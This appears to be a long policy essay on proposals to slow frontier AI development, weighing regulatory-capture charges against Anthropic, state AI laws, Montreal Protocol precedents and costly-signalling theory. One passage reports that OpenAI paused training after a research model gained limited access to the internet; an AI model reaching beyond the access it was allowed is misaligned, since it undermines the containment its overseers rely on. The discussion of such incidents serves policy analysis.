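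The waiting period probably hurts the leader more than its rivals, because delay does the most harm to the company whose new model is furthest ahead of anything else it could use. If "significantly greater" means greater than any model already in use, only the leader would ever have to wait. A company trying to protect its lead would therefore be unlikely to invent this rule.

The plan also contains a capability trigger. In September, Amodei had suggested two ways of pacing: limiting the computing power that companies devote to capabilities research, or blocking models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. It also favors a leader more than a limit on computing power, which would first constrain the companies with the most chips. A company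 can pass a capability trigger by proving that its safeguards work, and the companies with the biggest safety teams are best placed to do that. Lifland and the AI Futures Project prefer the limit on computing power.

Open-weight developers would probably have the most trouble with an early halt threshold. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards, which is a good reason to hold open-weight models to a stricter standard before release. These models are also the cheap alternative to what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, so a stricter standard for them raises the strongest suspicion of regulatory capture, even if the rule is right.

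### Sacks, Karpf and a leaked bill

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups, and Fortune (2026) found him repeating the charge the following August. Because he made the charge before the plan existed and didn't change it when the plan appeared, it is weak evidence about the plan's contents.

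Sacks's better argument is that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission, as *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported in September. AI executives and researchers had already answered that they don't believe they can safely slow the race on their own (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei says "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this, because in it a leader that fears disaster still races if it expects its rival to. But a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would also insist on a law.

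Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, attacks Amodei from the other direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a response to the September essay. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race, that every proposal in the essay would benefit it, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares. He is especially scathing about the evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside a bank and still be effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator whom the company invites in has no such backing, and if its staff earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them do, they will end up applying for jobs there. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

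The November plan meets part of this criticism. It would make the evaluators compulsory and give the government power to stop a model. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, also reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two more concessions: that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company using regulation to protect itself would oppose both.

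On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

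Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reported the reply of Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying. Cimino said that the draft turned proposals the company had been making for months into legislation, and that the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

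The draft is evidence of self-interest, but not of the kind Sacks alleges. A company trying to crush its rivals with regulation would want strict rules, and this bill was lenient. The draft looks more like ordinary lobbying by a company that expects the rules to apply to itself. The November plan may show what Amodei wanted all along, or what he was prepared to ask for after the backlash.

Leading companies could also benefit from a slowdown even if they had no smaller rivals. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a rule that slowed them all would save each a great deal without changing their order, much as a cartel does. On 30 November, the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits within hours of Amodei, which is consistent with either a shared fear or a shared interest. But such an arrangement would be hard to sustain. By Gan's formula, a leader that halves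 its speed loses most of its lead, and followers outside the agreement could soon sell nearly the same thing for less. The companies would therefore gain from a slowdown mainly if something also held back those followers, so the rules for outsiders deserve more scrutiny than the speed limit itself.

### Whom the state laws cover

The best evidence against Sacks is the laws Anthropic has supported. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed in September 2025, and the law has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.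 Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each new model and reporting serious safety incidents.

Few start-ups will get near the limit on operations. An H100 chip performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic for a large training run, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million at $2 an hour.

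New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law, and it now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

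These laws would be a poor way to raise small rivals' costs, because small rivals are mostly exempt. Amodei made this point in reply to Sacks in October 2025, and added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. The leading companies also didn't agree that state regulation was good for them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political committee that campaigned against strict state laws, though by November 2026 he was calling for shared limits.

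The thresholds don't settle whether a federal law would protect the leader's advantage. The companies that could threaten Anthropic's position are newcomers with billions from investors, rather than start-ups with $200 million in sales. These newcomers would train at the frontier and might soon pass $500 million in sales. Amodei's outline would require evaluators at "all frontier AI companies". If every company with at least $500 million in revenue had to pay the $20 million from the earlier example, one just past that line would pay about 4% of its revenue, 80 times the leader's share. Exempting such a company for longer would be fairer to it but less safe, since a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it sells anything. A law could reduce this conflict by having the government pay for the tests, or by charging each company in proportion to its revenue.

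### What the companies gave up

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, arguing in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. According to *Time* magazine's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company still promised to delay development if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe significant. This condition is sensible for a company worried about careless rivals, but a company is also least likely to lose its position by delaying when it is ahead.

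By November Anthropic had accepted some limits on itself. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve its successors, and was delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

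These steps would slow Anthropic, but not by much. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland's estimates and theirs both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently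 didn't expect the steps to hurt the company much.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei recommends for everyone. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the inadequacy of the offer left him nearly speechless. A sincere company would leave such a gap if it feared losing ground to rivals that didn't wait, but so would a company that cared mainly about staying ahead. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also admits that its strategy of pulling rivals towards better practices works best when it is in front.

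OpenAI stopped more abruptly. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It has since run its frontier training without a live internet connection.

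The September pause lasted 11 days, about an eighth of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones in December. OpenAI accepted that delay alone, with no guarantee that anyone else would stop. However, it was repairing a failure in its own containment, and a company interested only in profit might have done the same to avoid a disaster or a scandal. Anthropic's delay had a smaller effect but followed no incident, so it is somewhat better evidence of caution for its own sake.

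### The 2023 letter for a six-month pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date, and no other company had a public model as good.

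The letter proposed an individual halt with grandfathering and a trigger exactly at the leader's level, the terms that hurt a leader most. But six months would probably not have been long enough for the others to catch up. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first rival model to overtake GPT-4 on the Arena leaderboard, about a year after the letter, and OpenAI had improved its model in the meantime.

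Some of the best-known signatories ran companies that were behind the leaders. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. He incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in the same month as the letter, reportedly bought thousands of chips within weeks, and released the chatbot Grok in November. Emad Mostaque's Stability AI released a language model in April. Neither man broke the letter's terms, because their models were far weaker than GPT-4. But a pause at that level would have given their companies time without restricting them, so their signatures are weak evidence of caution, and a leader's support for a universal halt is equally weak.

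OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the letter in April because it lacked technical detail about where to pause, though he said the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. In May he asked the US Senate for a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. OpenAI, the leader, had rejected a rule that would have let its rivals catch up and proposed one that might have slowed them, as Stigler would have predicted. But Altman also asked Congress to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold.

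Most of the more than 30,000 signatories had no AI company to protect. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, had no frontier model to sell and nothing to gain from a delay at OpenAI. He later led an international scientific report on AI safety, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design safer systems.

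## Terms that countries behind have accepted: the Montreal Protocol and proposals for AI

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard gases for refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. In September 1986 DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced its support for international limits on them. European competitors suspected that it meant to profit from the limits. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, including China and India, which used few CFCs at the time and expected to need many more.

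### What DuPont stood to gain

DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health, and then lobbied against regulation for a decade. On 4 March 1988, with the Protocol signed but not yet in force, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence still didn't show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

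James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that DuPont backed a ban because it expected an advantage in selling the substitutes. CFCs were cheap, and many companies could make them. The substitutes required research that few companies could afford, and they would sell for several times the price. But hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were still on the market.

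The timing fits this account only partly. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1981, when regulation looked unlikely, and had none ready to manufacture in 1986. It also had a defensive reason to want a treaty, because an environmental group had sued to make the US government regulate CFCs, and American rules would have bound DuPont but not its foreign competitors. DuPont's March 1988 decision went well beyond what the Protocol required. DuPont probably acted in 1986 to avoid worse regulation and in 1988 because of the evidence, and found both moves easier because it expected to profit from the substitutes.

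Governments also favoured limits that suited them. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a ban on CFCs in spray cans, which most of them already had. The European Community, whose factories had plenty of spare capacity, proposed a cap on production capacity. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, pointed out in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that each side wanted a rule that would put a substantial burden on the other side and none on itself. They settled on equal percentage cuts from each country's 1986 level.

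### What brought in China and India

Equal percentage cuts still left the heaviest users with the largest allowances. Americans used more than a kilogram of CFCs per person in 1986, so after the 50% cut planned for 1998 they would still have been allowed more than half a kilogram. The treaty let a developing country delay its cuts for ten years, but only while it used less than 0.3 kilograms per person. It also offered no definite sum to help with the cost of switching away from CFCs, and China and India stayed out.

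Although their industries were small, the two countries had bargaining power because of their population. With about 1.9 billion people, they would have used 570,000 tonnes of CFCs a year at 0.3 kilograms per person, about half of what the world used in 1986. But the Protocol's members had agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling to them soon afterwards. Restrictions on goods containing CFCs were to follow, which mattered to any country that hoped to export refrigerators.

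In London in June 1990 the members changed the goal from halving CFCs to ending them, and set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The United States had opposed a new fund until about two weeks before the meeting. The fund started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised another $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

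| Limit on CFC use | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1989, at the 1986 level | 1999, at the average for 1995–97 |
| Partial cuts | 75% by 1994 | 50% by 2005, 85% by 2007 |
| Complete end | 1996 | 2010 |

The complete phase-out answered the charge that the treaty locked in rich countries' advantage. Under the 1987 terms, a rich country's past use entitled it to a larger share for as long as the treaty lasted. Later terms reduced that entitlement to zero, and from 2010 the same rule applied to every country. Developing countries also had more time to phase out their use. They were meant to have ten years longer than industrial countries, and the gap grew to 14 when industrial countries moved their end date from 2000 to 1996.

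Developing countries also got some protection against broken promises. The fund is run by a committee of 14 members, seven from each group of countries. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs a majority in both groups. A developing country that isn't receiving the promised money or technology can say so formally, and the other members may not start proceedings against it for missing its targets until they have met to consider the matter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its non-nuclear members no similar protection if the nuclear powers break their promises.

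Access to substitutes was the weakest of the terms. Under the London text, members were to transfer technology under "fair and most favourable conditions", but private companies owned the technology. Jayashree Watal, an Indian trade negotiator who studied the question, reported that a foreign owner asked an Indian firm to pay $25 million for the right to make HFC-134a, the main substitute for refrigerators. The firm thought the price was several times too high. The Indian chemical company SRF eventually developed its own process.

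The fund's budgets since 1991 total more than $5 billion. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC factories, and China shut nearly all of its remaining production in 2007, two and a half years early. Global CFC use fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001, and to almost nothing after 2010. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

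The delay let China expand production, and by the late 1990s it was the world's largest maker of CFCs. Some producers later cheated. Air monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan detected a rise in emissions of one CFC from eastern China of about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2017, which had largely disappeared by 2019. The ozone layer could withstand both the expanded production and the cheating because the damage from CFCs builds up slowly and roughly in proportion to the amount released.

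Two other things made the bargain easier than one over AI would be. First, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the benefits of the 1987 cuts to Americans at more than a hundred times their cost, so the United States, as the leader, could pay other countries to join and still gain far more than it spent. Second, CFCs could be replaced. China wanted refrigerators, and refrigerators can run on other gases. A country that wants more capable AI has no such substitute, because the halt forbids the capability itself.

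### Letting the follower catch up

The AI proposal closest to the ten-year delay is Plan A, which *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends through a story. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and development slows so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Dozens of companies around the world catch up to the frontier in the meantime, so a Chinese negotiator could hardly argue that the deal locks in the leader's advantage.

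In the essay *total research transparency would be nice*, a staff member of the AI testing organisation METR favours full openness but points out that it would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and much of the American lead over China. The writer expects the world to settle for something more limited, built on outside audits.

According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States' share of the world's AI computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. The American advantage would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. If the deal then collapsed into a race, China would be in a much stronger position to win than it is today. Forethought broadly sympathises with Plan A, but it considers a Chinese victory dire and would like a version that keeps more of the present balance.

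The race itself would also be more dangerous. Plan A holds back software while computing power grows, about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It is meant to guard against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times the computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion would be about 25 times as fast by 2033 and about 600 times as fast by 2040. What might have taken a year would then take less than a day, and many more companies and countries would have the means to start it.

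Plan A would deter cheating by placing each country's data centres within reach of the other's forces, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A country that caught the other cheating would destroy the other's data centres. Forethought doubts that it would go through with this, since it would lose its own data centres in return, and most of both economies would by then depend on them. That doubt seems right, because a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would ruin the country that made it, especially if the evidence of cheating may be unclear.

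In Gan's model of a pause, too, dividing computing power more equally means each side has to spend more on monitoring the other. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up so much faster that deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Even if nobody cheats, having more developers at the frontier raises the chance of an accident. Suppose each has a 2% chance a year of losing control of a system, independently of the others. The yearly risk is 2% with one developer, about 4% with two, and about 38% with 24. These numbers are invented, and Plan A's defenders would say that slow development under public scrutiny makes each developer much safer than it is now. But scrutiny would have to cut each developer's risk by about 95% to bring the total for 24 of them back to that of one. A narrower allowance, an individual halt at the leader's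 present level, would be safer because it lets the follower catch up while adding one developer to the frontier, or a few, instead of dozens.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in Biden's National Security Council, considers letting China catch up before a deal but rejects the idea as a gamble on Beijing's goodwill. The United States would have to hope that China kept the agreement and didn't use its new systems against American security. He also recalls that when the two governments held talks on AI safety in 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls.

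The objection has merit, but it also applies to an agreement that kept the American lead, because China would have to hope that the United States didn't use its better systems against China. A catch-up allowance spreads that risk over both countries but doesn't remove it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay posted on a forum for AI safety, criticizes Plan A for a different reason. The plan describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's computers, but explains little about how the two would settle a dispute over whether a new method was safe. In one episode of the story, the two presidents bargain, make threats and yell at each other until Xi gives way. The essay argues that agreements are supposed to replace such contests with a procedure, and that any procedure acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. One of Plan A's creators replied that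 even the process in the story would be an improvement on the present, and invited better ideas. One such idea is the Multilateral Fund's rule that both groups must agree. With only two governments that matter, though, the rule would give each a veto, and the drafters would still have to decide what happens when one uses it.

### Paying the follower with AI

An AI agreement could offer countries a share in AI, much as the Montreal Protocol offered them money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis et al., 2025) distinguishes three things a leading country could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power; access to finished systems; and the income those systems earn.

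Access to the leader's best model is the easiest benefit to give. Under a universal halt, the leader could let Chinese hospitals and laboratories use the model on the same terms as American ones. China would get most of the economic benefit of the better system without building it. But the leader would run the model on its own computers and could cut off access in an afternoon. Payments to other countries would be almost as easy to stop. The United States nearly refused to contribute to the ozone fund before it was set up, and a government that had come to depend on a yearly payment from Washington would have to worry about every American election.

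The leader can't easily take back chips, published research or model weights, and they are what a follower would use to break out of the halt. A follower will value a benefit more if it can keep it, but by providing such a benefit, the leader usually makes cheating easier. The ozone fund didn't have this problem, because once it had paid to convert a refrigerator factory, nobody could undo the conversion, and the new equipment was no help in making CFCs.

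Recent trade deals between the United States and China consist mostly of concessions that either country can reverse. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that the United States eased its controls on some AI chips, while China suspended its controls on rare earths, but only until November 2026. Such deals can work as long as each side has something the other needs, but they are a poor basis for a halt meant to last many years, because the follower's loss grows with every year it stays behind.

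A partial solution would be to share systems that are useful but poor at AI research. Giving China the weights of a medical model, for example, would permanently help Chinese patients and do little to help China overtake other countries in AI. Developers would have to show that nobody could easily retrain the model for other purposes, but today's open-weight models are often cheap to retrain.

### Threatening to restrict trade

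The Montreal Protocol combined its payments with trade restrictions, and some American proposals for AI rely mainly on threatening such restrictions. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to pace AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Washington could most obviously throttle the supply of American chips and chipmaking equipment, but it could also restrict other trade.

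*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade in China Focus, takes three conditions for such a threat to work from the political scientist William Norris and uses them to explain why tariffs and export controls have mostly failed to change China's behavior. The country making the threat must need the trade less than its target does. The target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere. And the demand must be small enough for the target to accept, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up what it considers essential to its survival.

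Threats over general trade do badly on the first two conditions. Andrade notes that Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers have earned more in China than at home, and that China controls about 70% of the world's rare earth supply. Between 2017 and 2024 China's share of direct American imports fell by eight percentage points, but total imports kept rising as companies bought through Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. A threat over AI chips alone does better for now, since Chinese developers have no equally good supplier. Beijing wants to end that dependence, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the government has signalled it will make customers keep using Huawei's chips, with foreign ones filling the gaps.

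Norris's third condition favours Goldstein and Salib's approach over a harsher one. China may well treat a demand to stop in second place for good as a matter of survival, and then no threat would be enough. Slowing down on equal terms would ask much less of it, so a smaller threat might be enough. If China won't accept permanent inferiority, that is also a reason to offer it better terms.

McGuire wants to use pressure differently, by tightening export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects that China would then welcome a deal that put even modest limits on the United States. He accepts that China would have little leverage in those talks, and expects it to comply because it would fear being caught. This plan has the same weakness as Anthropic's in May, because a leader that far ahead has less reason to sign.

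The Protocol's trade restrictions applied to every country outside the treaty and ended for each one when it joined, with no further bargaining. China knew in 1991 exactly what it had to do to keep trading. Either version of the threat would need to work the same way. American chip controls have changed several times since 2022 for reasons unrelated to safety, so Chinese officials would want the text of the agreement to state that joining would end them.

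### Setting a date for the limits to end

A country that can't get equality at the start may accept inequality for a fixed time, as Japan did in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty, one of the agreements that Finke surveys as precedents for AI, allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. It was to last until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. Earlier that year, its navy had asked for designs for the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built, and it began building the ship in November 1937.

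The treaty held back an arms race for well over a decade, so a temporary agreement has some value. But Japan spent the last two years preparing for its end, and Finke expects AI developers to do the same if they are confident that nobody will renew the limits. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, or ten times in five years. At that rate, if a five-year limit on training runs left countries free to build data centres, they would have roughly a thousand times as much computing power when it ended as when it began.

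Finke therefore compares a fixed date with other conditions for relaxing the limits. He puts most weight on accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop. He puts less weight on how much sovereignty it leaves each country and how easily everyone can verify it, and least on whether earlier treaties provide a precedent. Of the four conditions below, only a fixed date has such a precedent.

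| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty preserved | Ease of verification | How a party could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | Prepare for a race in advance |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Cause an incident to prolong the limits |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Refuse to join, if the treaty requires its membership |
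| Enough progress in safety | High | Medium | Medium | Aim research at passing the test instead of at safety |

A follower that suspected the leader of wanting to stay ahead would worry most about the second and third conditions, because the leader could use them to prolong the halt indefinitely. The fourth is the most accurate, but nobody yet knows how to write it. Finke considers requiring a system whose safeguards withstand determined attack, but such a condition could easily look satisfied when it was not. In the work he cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on one system and none defeated it on all ten test cases, but several people in a later open challenge did so within five days.

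Finke's recommendation borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which preceded the Montreal Protocol. The convention's members didn't know enough to agree on limits, so they agreed to do research and decide later. Finke reverses the order because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thins. The limits on AI would start at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let the agreement end.

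These terms would protect China from an indefinite halt, since an extension would need its consent, but not from the race that followed. If the talks failed after five years, the United States would start that race with its lead intact and probably with more chips, so the country that proposed the halt might have the most to gain from the talks failing.

Limits that continued until both sides agreed to lift them would have the opposite fault, because the leader could keep them in place by refusing. The drafters could instead relax the limits for the follower alone if the two sides failed to agree, then hold both countries to the same ceiling once the follower caught up. This would give China a reason to sign and the United States a reason to negotiate seriously before the five years were up. It would also mean accepting a second country at the frontier just after the two governments had failed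 to agree on what was safe.

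## How to tell caution from an attempt to keep a lead

The text of a proposal for an early halt doesn't show whether the leader is sincere about the danger or only wants to stay ahead. Outsiders don't even agree on whom such a proposal helps. Global Times read Amodei's September essay as a plan to hold China back, while Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, read it as a plan that would help China.

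Watching who proposes a halt and who refuses doesn't help much. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader finds a pause worthwhile at a lower estimate of the harm than its follower does, so two governments that agree about the danger may honestly disagree about a halt.

The follower needs a costly signal, meaning an act that a sincere leader would take and an opportunist would find too expensive to imitate.

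### Job applicants, threats and reassurance

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out the logic for job applicants, whose ability an employer can't see before hiring them. In the example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education doesn't make anyone better at the job, and each unit costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, only the more productive workers find it worth meeting, so the employer can tell them apart. This works because education costs the more productive workers less, since everyone would make the same choice if it cost them all the same.

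*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) applies the idea to governments. A government can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, or tie its hands by making a public promise that its own citizens will punish it for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders who use either method never bluff. They do better on average by tying their hands, although doing so makes war more likely.

A government proposing a halt has to reassure a rival instead of threatening it. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that this is possible if trustworthy governments will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones, and discussed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as an example. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. In December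 1988 he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal from Eastern Europe of thousands of tanks, which the Soviet Union would have needed to invade Western Europe.

### A concession that costs between 5 and 10

Suppose a leader proposes an early universal halt, and the follower will accept only if the leader makes a concession first. Acceptance locks in the leader's advantage, which is worth 4 to the leader whether it is sincere or opportunistic. Acceptance also lowers the risk of catastrophe, which is worth 6 to a sincere leader and 1 to an opportunist. The sincere leader therefore gains 10 from acceptance and the opportunist gains 5. Both would give up 3 to secure acceptance, and neither would give up 12. Only a concession that requires giving up between 5 and 10 distinguishes them, because the sincere leader would make it and the opportunist would refuse.

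The weak point is the assumption that both types value the lead equally. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive country has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one, so it will give up at least as much to seem harmless. In the example, if the opportunist valued the lead at 9 instead of 4, it too would gain 10 from acceptance, and no concession that set both types back equally could show which was which.

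The follower could then ask the leader to give up some or all of its lead. If the leader had to give up its whole advantage, the sincere type would still gain 6 from the halt and the opportunist only 1, however much the opportunist had valued its lead. Any further loss between 1 and 6 would separate them, because only the sincere type would accept it. This restores Spence's condition, since giving up a lead does more harm to a leader that values it more.

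Real signals are less clear-cut. Suppose the follower starts out 30% confident that the leader is sincere, and expects 90% of sincere leaders and 20% of opportunists to make a certain concession. Out of 100 leaders, 27 sincere ones and 14 opportunists would make it. The follower's confidence should therefore rise to 27/41, or about 66%, if the leader makes the concession, and fall to about 5% if the leader refuses. A speech that every leader would give, sincere or not, leaves it at 30%.

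*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, almost all students. The experiment paired players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Benign players earned most when both sides cooperated, and hostile players earned most by cheating a partner who cooperated. Each pair played two rounds, with first-round stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice those of the second. At the lowest stakes, benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals, because hostile players copied them at little loss to themselves. At the highest stakes, benign players sent nearly 85% of the cooperative signals, but many of them no longer dared to cooperate.

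If about half the players were benign overall, as the design implies, those percentages would raise a 30% belief to at most 39% after the cheapest signals and to about 71% after the most costly. The 66% in the example is therefore near the top of what signals achieved in the laboratory. Initial distrust also reduced cooperation more than Kydd's theory predicts. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. These results come from students playing for a dollar, but governments have more to lose and probably aren't more trusting.

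Whether 66% is enough depends on what the follower stands to lose. If it gains 3 by signing when the leader is sincere and loses 4 when the leader isn't, it should sign at any confidence above 4/7, or about 57%. If better terms, such as an automatic release, cut that loss from 4 to 1, the follower needs only 25% and could sign at its original 30% without learning anything about the leader. A follower that can't find out the leader's motive can therefore try to bargain for terms that make the motive matter less.

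### Four ways to pay

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. The examples below show how a leader proposing an AI halt might use each.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Abandoning a half-finished training run |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Hosting foreign inspectors every year |
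| Tied hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A law that frees the follower on a set date |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money or goods back by keeping its promise | Chips that a neutral country holds until the follower is free |

In Quek's experiments, all four made a promise more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when the cost was low. CSET has suggested AI versions of each, and it counts long-term verification and tracking chips in data centres as installment costs.

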